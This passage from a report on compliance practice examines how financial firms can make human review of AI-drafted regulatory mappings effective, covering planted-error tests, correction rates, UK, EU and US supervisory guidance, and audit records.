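Reading the source before the draft gives an analyst the best chance of noticing an omission. For Article 9(4)(c) of DORA, the analyst would mark the duties in the text before opening the AI's list. If the analyst has marked physical access and the list mentions only logins, the gap is obvious. The experiments don't show that this order makes people more accurate overall. Everett and colleagues found improvements with either order, and the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* still adopted wrong advice after making their own estimates.

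If analysts record their own answer before seeing the AI's, the firm can see when the AI changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better. But having analysts read every regulatory change first would use up much of the time that AI saves. A firm could require a recorded first answer for decisions about scope and exemptions, and for a random tenth of other drafts.

Every claim in the draft should also appear beside the exact passage that supports it. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025) gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or the complaints with AI highlighting. The highlighting made the students more efficient. It also sends the reader to the original without adding a second text that may be wrong, as a summary does.

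Grounding an AI tool in legal sources also seems to help. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), law students completed six legal tasks with different kinds of AI. Those who used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, did not introduce more hallucinations into their work.

The display has to include enough of the surrounding text. If it showed only point (c) of Article 9(4), the analyst would not see the "shall" in the line above. Analysts also need easy access to the whole document, because a duty that the model overlooked won't be highlighted.

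A model's explanation is a poor substitute for the source. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has answered. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict while stating confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that an amendment had replaced, an error that a regulatory change team needs to catch. The firm can still use the scores to decide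 which drafts need review.

Asking for a written reason makes it harder to approve a draft without reading it. The reason should be specific, because "Reviewed and correct" could go on any draft. To write "Article 16 does not apply because we passed the size limit in 2024", an analyst has to have checked a provision and a fact, and a colleague can check both. Confirming a draft should also take as much effort as correcting it. On the US housing department's form, agreeing to a deletion took less writing than overruling it. Little direct evidence shows that written reasons catch more errors, so a firm should compare the share of errors analysts catch with and without them. It should also look for reasons copied from the draft.

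A test with known errors shows how much a second reader adds. Suppose the first reader catches 26 of 40 errors. If the second reader, who hasn't seen the first one's decisions, catches nine of the other 14, the pair catches 35 of 40, or 88%. If the second reader catches only three, the pair catches 73%, and the firm might do better to choose someone with different knowledge. The second reader can also be another AI model, which halved the wrong citations in Demir's test, but models often share errors.

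Nobody has established how many drafts an analyst can safely review in a day. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often, but they made larger errors when they followed it. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or short of time, according to Midwest Frontier AI.

A firm can base an analyst's daily limit on how long a careful review takes. If a review takes an hour and the analyst has six hours a day for reviews, the limit is six drafts. An analyst who signs off 30 drafts in a day is reviewing them much faster than the firm planned. The limit should also account for length, because AI can produce a 90-page document as easily as a short one.

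The person who signs must know enough to disagree. Midwest Frontier AI argues that people shouldn't be learning the subject from the AI output they are checking, because the AI may persuade them. An experiment with an older model also suggests that expertise matters. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that GPT-4 improved law students' answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not their essays, and that its effect depended heavily on each student's skill. The right person also depends on the decision:

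| Decision | Who should confirm it | What that person can add |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover or exempt the firm? | A lawyer | Definitions in other laws and recent guidance |
| Does the sentence impose a duty? | A trained analyst | Conditions and exceptions elsewhere in the text |
| Which controls does it affect? | The people who run the controls | Procedures that the catalogue omits or describes badly |
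| Are the controls sufficient? | A compliance officer, with evidence from the people who run them | Test results and knowledge of the firm's risks |

If a reviewer confirms only the affected controls, the record should not show that they approved the legal interpretation. If one signature covers the whole draft, each reviewer may assume that someone else checked the difficult part.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

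A firm can measure the share of errors its analysts catch by planting errors and counting how many they find. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of luggage. Ordinary records can't provide the analysts' catch rate because they don't include the errors analysts missed.

To create the test, someone outside the review team changes one thing in each of a set of drafts that experts have confirmed. The changes should resemble errors the firm's software makes, and each altered draft should look like ordinary work. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes an inbox for testing how clinicians handle AI-drafted messages, isolated so that errors don't reach patients. But people who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual. Mixing altered drafts into the normal queue gives a more realistic result, but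 the software must block every altered draft before it can create a task.

Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not when. Too many planted errors would make analysts unusually suspicious. If a team reviews 400 mappings a month, the firm could plant errors in eight of them (2%) and reach 40 in five months.

Suppose the analysts catch 26 of the 40. The catch rate is 65%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. If 8% of the AI's drafts are wrong, the share still wrong after sign-off is

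8% × (1 − 0.65) = 2.8%

The share of drafts still wrong after sign-off could be from 1.8% to 4%, because the catch rate is uncertain. Analysts can also introduce errors, so the firm should include some drafts it knows to be correct and count how many the analysts spoil. If they wrongly change 1% of the correct drafts, the share still wrong after sign-off rises from 2.8% to 3.7%.

The overall rate can hide large differences between kinds of error. The 40 planted errors might break down like this:

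| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | 10 | 9 |
| Wrong paragraph cited | 10 | 8 |
| Exception left out | 10 | 6 |
| Whole duty left out | 10 | 3 |

Most real errors may be harder to spot than a wrong deadline. If half of the software's real errors are missing duties, 30% are missing exceptions, and deadlines and paragraphs account for 10% each, analysts catch only 50% of real errors, and 4% of drafts remain wrong after sign-off. The firm should use this weighted catch rate when it sets its confidence thresholds.

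Displaying passages better might help with exceptions, but the low score for missing duties in the breakdown is a reason to have analysts read the source first. The firm can then plant new errors and see whether the catch rate improves.

A firm should be careful about ranking analysts by their results, because someone who catches seven of ten planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Promptly showing analysts the errors they missed is more useful, since immediate feedback reduced deference to faulty AI in the Wharton experiment.

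### What a low correction rate means

Many teams already track the correction rate, which is the share of drafts that analysts change. If analysts change only drafts that are wrong, it equals the share of wrong drafts multiplied by the catch rate. A low figure can therefore mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them carefully:

| | Drafts that are wrong | Catch rate | Drafts corrected | Drafts still wrong |
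|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, attentive analysts | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Poor drafts, inattentive analysts | 10% | 20% | 2% | 8% |

Both teams would report a correction rate of 2%, but the second leaves 16 times as many errors uncorrected. Once a firm has measured the catch rate, it can estimate how many drafts were wrong before review. If analysts correct 5.2% of drafts and catch 65% of errors, about 8% of the drafts were wrong.

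A high correction rate can also be misleading, because people edit for style as well as to fix errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft they used, and the drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies. Researchers often measured how much of the text changed, but shortening a paragraph changes far more text than replacing "may" with "must". A compliance team should record whether each edit changed a duty, a deadline, a citation or a control, and count only the edits that did in the correction rate.

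A team that hasn't planted any errors can still investigate a low correction rate by having an independent expert check 100 confirmed drafts. The expert would probably find one error or none in drafts from the attentive team in the table, and would find about eight in drafts from the inattentive team.

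## What supervisors expect of human review, and what record to keep

An examiner who asks why a firm did nothing about a new rule will want better evidence than a low correction rate, but it is less clear what would be enough. Financial authorities in the UK, the EU and the United States don't seem to have written any rule specifically for software that reads regulatory changes. They rely on general law, which holds a firm responsible for complying whatever tools it uses, and on guidance about AI, much of which is about how firms treat customers.

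### Named managers under UK law

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of UK financial firms, does not intend to write AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Its existing rules require firms to have adequate procedures for staying compliant and to keep orderly records that let the FCA check compliance. If a firm misses a rule because its software did, the firm gets no allowance for that.

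UK law also holds individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a firm must record what each senior manager is responsible for. The regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

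The bank that started holding cryptocurrency in June didn't update its relevance profile until September. Suppose the filter set aside a rule on crypto custody in July and the bank then broke it. If the head of compliance was responsible for tracking new rules, her case depends on the steps she took. She has a good answer if she had arranged for departments to report new products and had chased the ones that didn't. An analyst's signature on every flagged change would be a poor defense if it was her only safeguard, because the software never flagged this rule.

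Large banks often make one senior manager responsible for compliance and another for technology, so it may be unclear who is accountable when a filter fails. The FCA has consulted on whether to prescribe a senior manager responsibility for AI, according to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*. Whatever the FCA decides, a firm can settle in writing who approves the thresholds, who owns the relevance profile and who can stop automatic filing.

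Nobody has defined what "reasonable steps" means for a manager who relies on AI. The Mills Review, a report on AI in retail finance that the FCA published in July 2026, acknowledges the problem. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that opaque decisions and models whose performance drifts could make it harder to identify the responsible person, or harder for that person to prove "meaningful human control". In January, a parliamentary committee had already asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. The Review left the regime unchanged, and A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* predicts clarification rather than change.

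### What the FCA's guidance adds

The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervisory work, its contact with industry and its programmes for testing AI. The examples help firms apply existing rules but do not add new ones. Departing from an example of good practice does not in itself break a rule, but a firm that does so should be able to explain how it meets the underlying requirement.

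According to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the examples cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Governance is the most relevant to a regulatory change team. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring.

Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and be ready to show evidence. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports similar warnings from lawyers, who expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 firms. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings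 do little to clarify what the regulator expects.

On 24 November, the FCA published a further statement, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on AI that takes actions by itself. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the statement's main point for firms is that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. So a contract can let a bank sue its vendor over a missed rule, but it does not transfer the duty to comply.

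The Mills Review is the most useful source on human review, although it only makes recommendations to the FCA. As Freshfields summarise it, review works only if reviewers have the right information and can question the output. The Review does not count a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves the machine's output, as a safeguard in itself. Firms have to decide where they need a person's approval, what that person should see and how to record any challenge, based on the risk and whether they can reverse the action.

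Reversibility is harder to judge in regulatory change than it sounds. Filing a publication as irrelevant can be reversed only if someone notices the mistake, though it looks like the most reversible step in the workflow because anyone can retrieve the document.

The Review also describes a scale of autonomy. People begin as operators who use AI on demand, later become approvers, and finally become observers who monitor results while the system acts within preset limits. A single workflow can have people at several points on this scale. In SureCloud's design, analysts approve every flagged change but are at most observers for the documents the filter archives.

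The FCA has suggested something similar for cyber security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes the FCA's observations on how firms use advanced AI to find weaknesses in their systems. The observations include human approval for higher-risk actions and limits on what a model may do, but they don't create expectations either. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, counts five bodies that produced material on AI in UK finance within 18 months. Each body has different legal powers, so a compliance team should record the legal status of each document it relies on.

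### The Financial Stability Board's proposal

The Financial Stability Board brings together financial authorities from the major economies, but it can't impose rules on firms. On 10 June 2026 it proposed "a menu of 12 sound practices" for adopting AI responsibly. The practices cover governance across an institution and each stage of developing and using an AI system, with case studies from firms. They are for boards and senior managers, and firms can apply them in proportion to their circumstances.

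More than 120 organisations and individuals commented on the draft, including JPMorgan, UBS and many sellers of compliance software. The FSB expected to publish the final report within months of the July deadline. It asked respondents whether the practices strike the right balance between AI in general and newer kinds such as generative AI, so the wording may change and a firm should not build its procedures around it. The practices could still influence supervision, because the FSB's member authorities also write national guidance.

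### American guidance on model risk

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk that was for years the main American text. They asked banks for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who understand a model, are independent of those who built it and have enough influence to get it changed. They also asked banks to compare a model's outputs with what happened.

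The agencies revised this guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. Within a single product, the guidance could cover a classifier that scores each publication's relevance but not a language model that drafts impact assessments. A bank would be unwise to validate only the classifier, since examiners can still criticise weak controls over the rest of the product. Neither version has the force of law, and the agencies confirmed in a 2021 rule that they don't take enforcement action for departures from guidance.

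Effective challenge demands more than sign-off. An analyst who corrects a wrong deadline has challenged only one output. To challenge the model, someone has to notice that the software often gets deadlines wrong in amended rules, and have the power to make the vendor fix it or to stop using the software for those rules. A firm needs to assign that job to somebody, because analysts with a queue to clear are unlikely to do it unasked.

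### Whether Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight mandatory, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life insurance. The list does not include sorting new rules and matching them to a firm's controls. The nearest entry covers AI that helps judicial authorities interpret the law, so it does not apply to a bank's compliance department.

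Adding functions could bring a firm's software within the Act. The list covers AI for evaluating workers' performance, or for allocating tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. Software that scored each analyst's accuracy and assigned reviews accordingly might therefore count as high-risk. A firm that measures catch rates should get legal advice before automating that step.

The high-risk requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

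Buyers can still use Article 14 as a checklist. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. A regulatory change tool might fail the last requirement if stopping the filter also stops the feed, since new publications would then reach nobody.

### A person at each decision, or tests of the results

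In February 2026 the Bank of England heard from industry that human review was failing to keep up. Participants in its AI Consortium, a forum where firms and officials discuss the technology, described traditional validation and controls as under strain now that generative and agentic AI is entering core processes, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. In May, executives from the Bank and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop, according to Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*.

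Firms have an interest in this argument because reviewers are expensive. The officials don't save that money, so their doubts are more persuasive. Still, accepting responsibility for a filter doesn't reveal its errors, so the senior manager who does so also needs a way to check whether it works.

Having a person review each decision is most justified where one mistake does serious harm. A wrong exemption can remove a whole regulation from the firm's list of duties, and a lawyer who reads the decision before it takes effect might prevent that. Reviewers may also know facts that aren't recorded in any system, such as a bank's habit of emailing appraisals, and they give the firm a named person who can explain the decision. The Mills Review adds a commercial reason. A firm that can't establish who is liable for losses from another company's AI agent will probably insist on human confirmation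 at each step, though the Review regards this as a source of friction.

The objection to relying on human review is that reviewers miss many errors, and the firm's records look the same whether they read a draft carefully or not. A law firm writing on Mondaq warns that putting a human in the loop does not fix a badly designed system. It lists other safeguards from an industry survey, including performance monitoring, backup systems and kill switches, though most of these also involve some human judgment.

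Testing the results shows whether the system works, and at high volume it costs less than reviewing every mapping. Of the 600 mappings with high scores in the earlier example, 12 were wrong. Reviewing all 600 would cost €36,000 and correct about eight of them. Suppose an expert instead checks a random 100 every month for €6,000, and the firm stops accepting mappings automatically if five or more are wrong. If a software update raised the error rate from 2% to 8%, the expert would discover this in the first month more than nine times out of ten. If the error rate stayed at 2%, the check would raise a false alarm in fewer than one month in 20.

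By the time the expert reported the problem, however, about 40 other wrong mappings would already be in use, and the firm would have to go back and find them. Unlike review, which can protect the case being reviewed, testing mainly protects later cases. Testing also needs enough cases to measure, so it cannot be the only safeguard for exemptions.

In regulatory change, "testing outcomes" means comparing decisions with an expert's answers, because a firm may never learn that it misread a rule, whereas a lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The Mills Review prefers live monitoring to a single validation at launch, which still makes sense here because vendors change models and regulators change how they write.

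Firms relied heavily on people when the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed them in 2024, and only 2% of AI uses made decisions with full autonomy. But 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, which makes it hard for them to challenge its output. The two authorities have since run a fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026).

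Supervisors also worry about many firms depending on the same models and suppliers. The Mills Review warns about this risk, which neither kind of check at a single firm can address. If 30 banks buy the same filter and it misreads a new type of notice, all 30 may miss the same rule. Each bank might dismiss the error in its own sample as bad luck, but a supervisor with all 30 records could see that the errors share a cause.

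### What the record must hold

Freshfields quote the Mills Review's view that a useful answer "is not enough if the basis for it cannot be reconstructed". Running the software again may not reconstruct that basis, because a language model may answer differently the second time and the vendor may have withdrawn the old version. The firm therefore has to save the output when the software produces it, along with everything that determined what happened next.

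This is an invented record for one mapping at an invented bank:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Case and reason for it | Mapping 0412, repeated because the bank opened a second data centre |
| Legal text | Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 (DORA), Article 9(4)(c) with the opening line of paragraph 4, Official Journal of 27 December 2022; copy saved 9 November 2026 |
| Facts about the firm | Profile version 14: a bank, lighter regime does not apply, two data centres |
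| Software | Mapping tool 5.3, language model version 2026-09-15, instructions version 22, control catalogue of 2 November 2026 |
| Output and score | Linked to control A-07 (logins and permissions); score 0.91 |
| Threshold in force | 0.97 for mappings since 1 October 2026, approved by the head of compliance; case sent to a reviewer |
| Reviewer | Maria Lindqvist, head of data-centre security; saw the full article and the proposed link, but not the score |
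| Time | Opened 12 November 2026 at 10:05, decided at 10:41 |
| Decision | Changed: kept A-07 and added P-03 (door badges) |
| Reason | "Point (c) covers physical access. The new site's badges are not part of A-07." |
| Left open | Whether the paper loan archive is an information asset; sent to the legal department, answer due 26 November |
| Result | Task for the owner of P-03, due 11 December 2026 |

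With this record, an examiner can see that the software found only half of the answer, that the threshold sent the case to a person, and that this person knew about doors. The record also shows that Lindqvist left open the question about the archive, which her signature would otherwise seem to cover.

The copy of the legal text matters because official websites replace old versions, and a link may lead to wording the reviewer never saw. The profile version matters because the firm can change while the law stays the same. If the profile had still listed one data centre, the examiner would know that the reviewer worked from wrong facts, and could ask who should have updated the profile.

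Reviewers should write the reason themselves. A model can produce a fluent explanation for a decision it did not make, and if software filled in the field automatically, the record would not show whether anyone had thought about the question. If the reason depends on confidential legal advice, the firm can record its position and refer to the advice, which stays in the lawyers' files.

Decisions need records even when nobody reviews them, as is the case for most. For each publication in the set-aside pile, the software can save the text it received, the date, the profile and model versions, the score and the cut-off. The firm in the earlier example would have 9,140 such entries a year, which is easy to store. When an examiner asks about a rule the firm missed, the firm can use its records to tell whether the feed never delivered it, the filter rejected it or an analyst closed it as a false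 alarm.

Some evidence applies to thousands of decisions at once, so the firm should keep it in a separate log and refer to it by version number. This log would record every change of model, instructions, threshold or profile, with the approver and the reason. It would also include test results, samples of the set-aside pile, planted errors and any occasion when the firm stopped automatic filing. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), which offers legal advice for UK firms, similarly recommends documenting how a firm uses and tests AI and how it fixes the problems it finds.

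The log is probably the best evidence that a senior manager took reasonable steps, provided it shows that someone acted on bad results. A log showing two years of falling recall and no response would help the regulator's case more than the manager's.

Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry in either record. If the legal department decides on 24 November that the loan archive does count, it adds a new entry that refers to the old one, so an examiner can still see what the bank believed on the 12th. The contract has to require the vendor to give notice before a model changes and to provide the firm's records in a readable form if the firm switches supplier.

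A firm can test its records before an examiner does. Once a quarter, someone from outside the team could pick ten decisions at random, including some that no person reviewed, and try to explain each one from the record alone. If they have to ask the analyst what happened, the record is incomplete, and the analyst may have left by the time an examiner asks.
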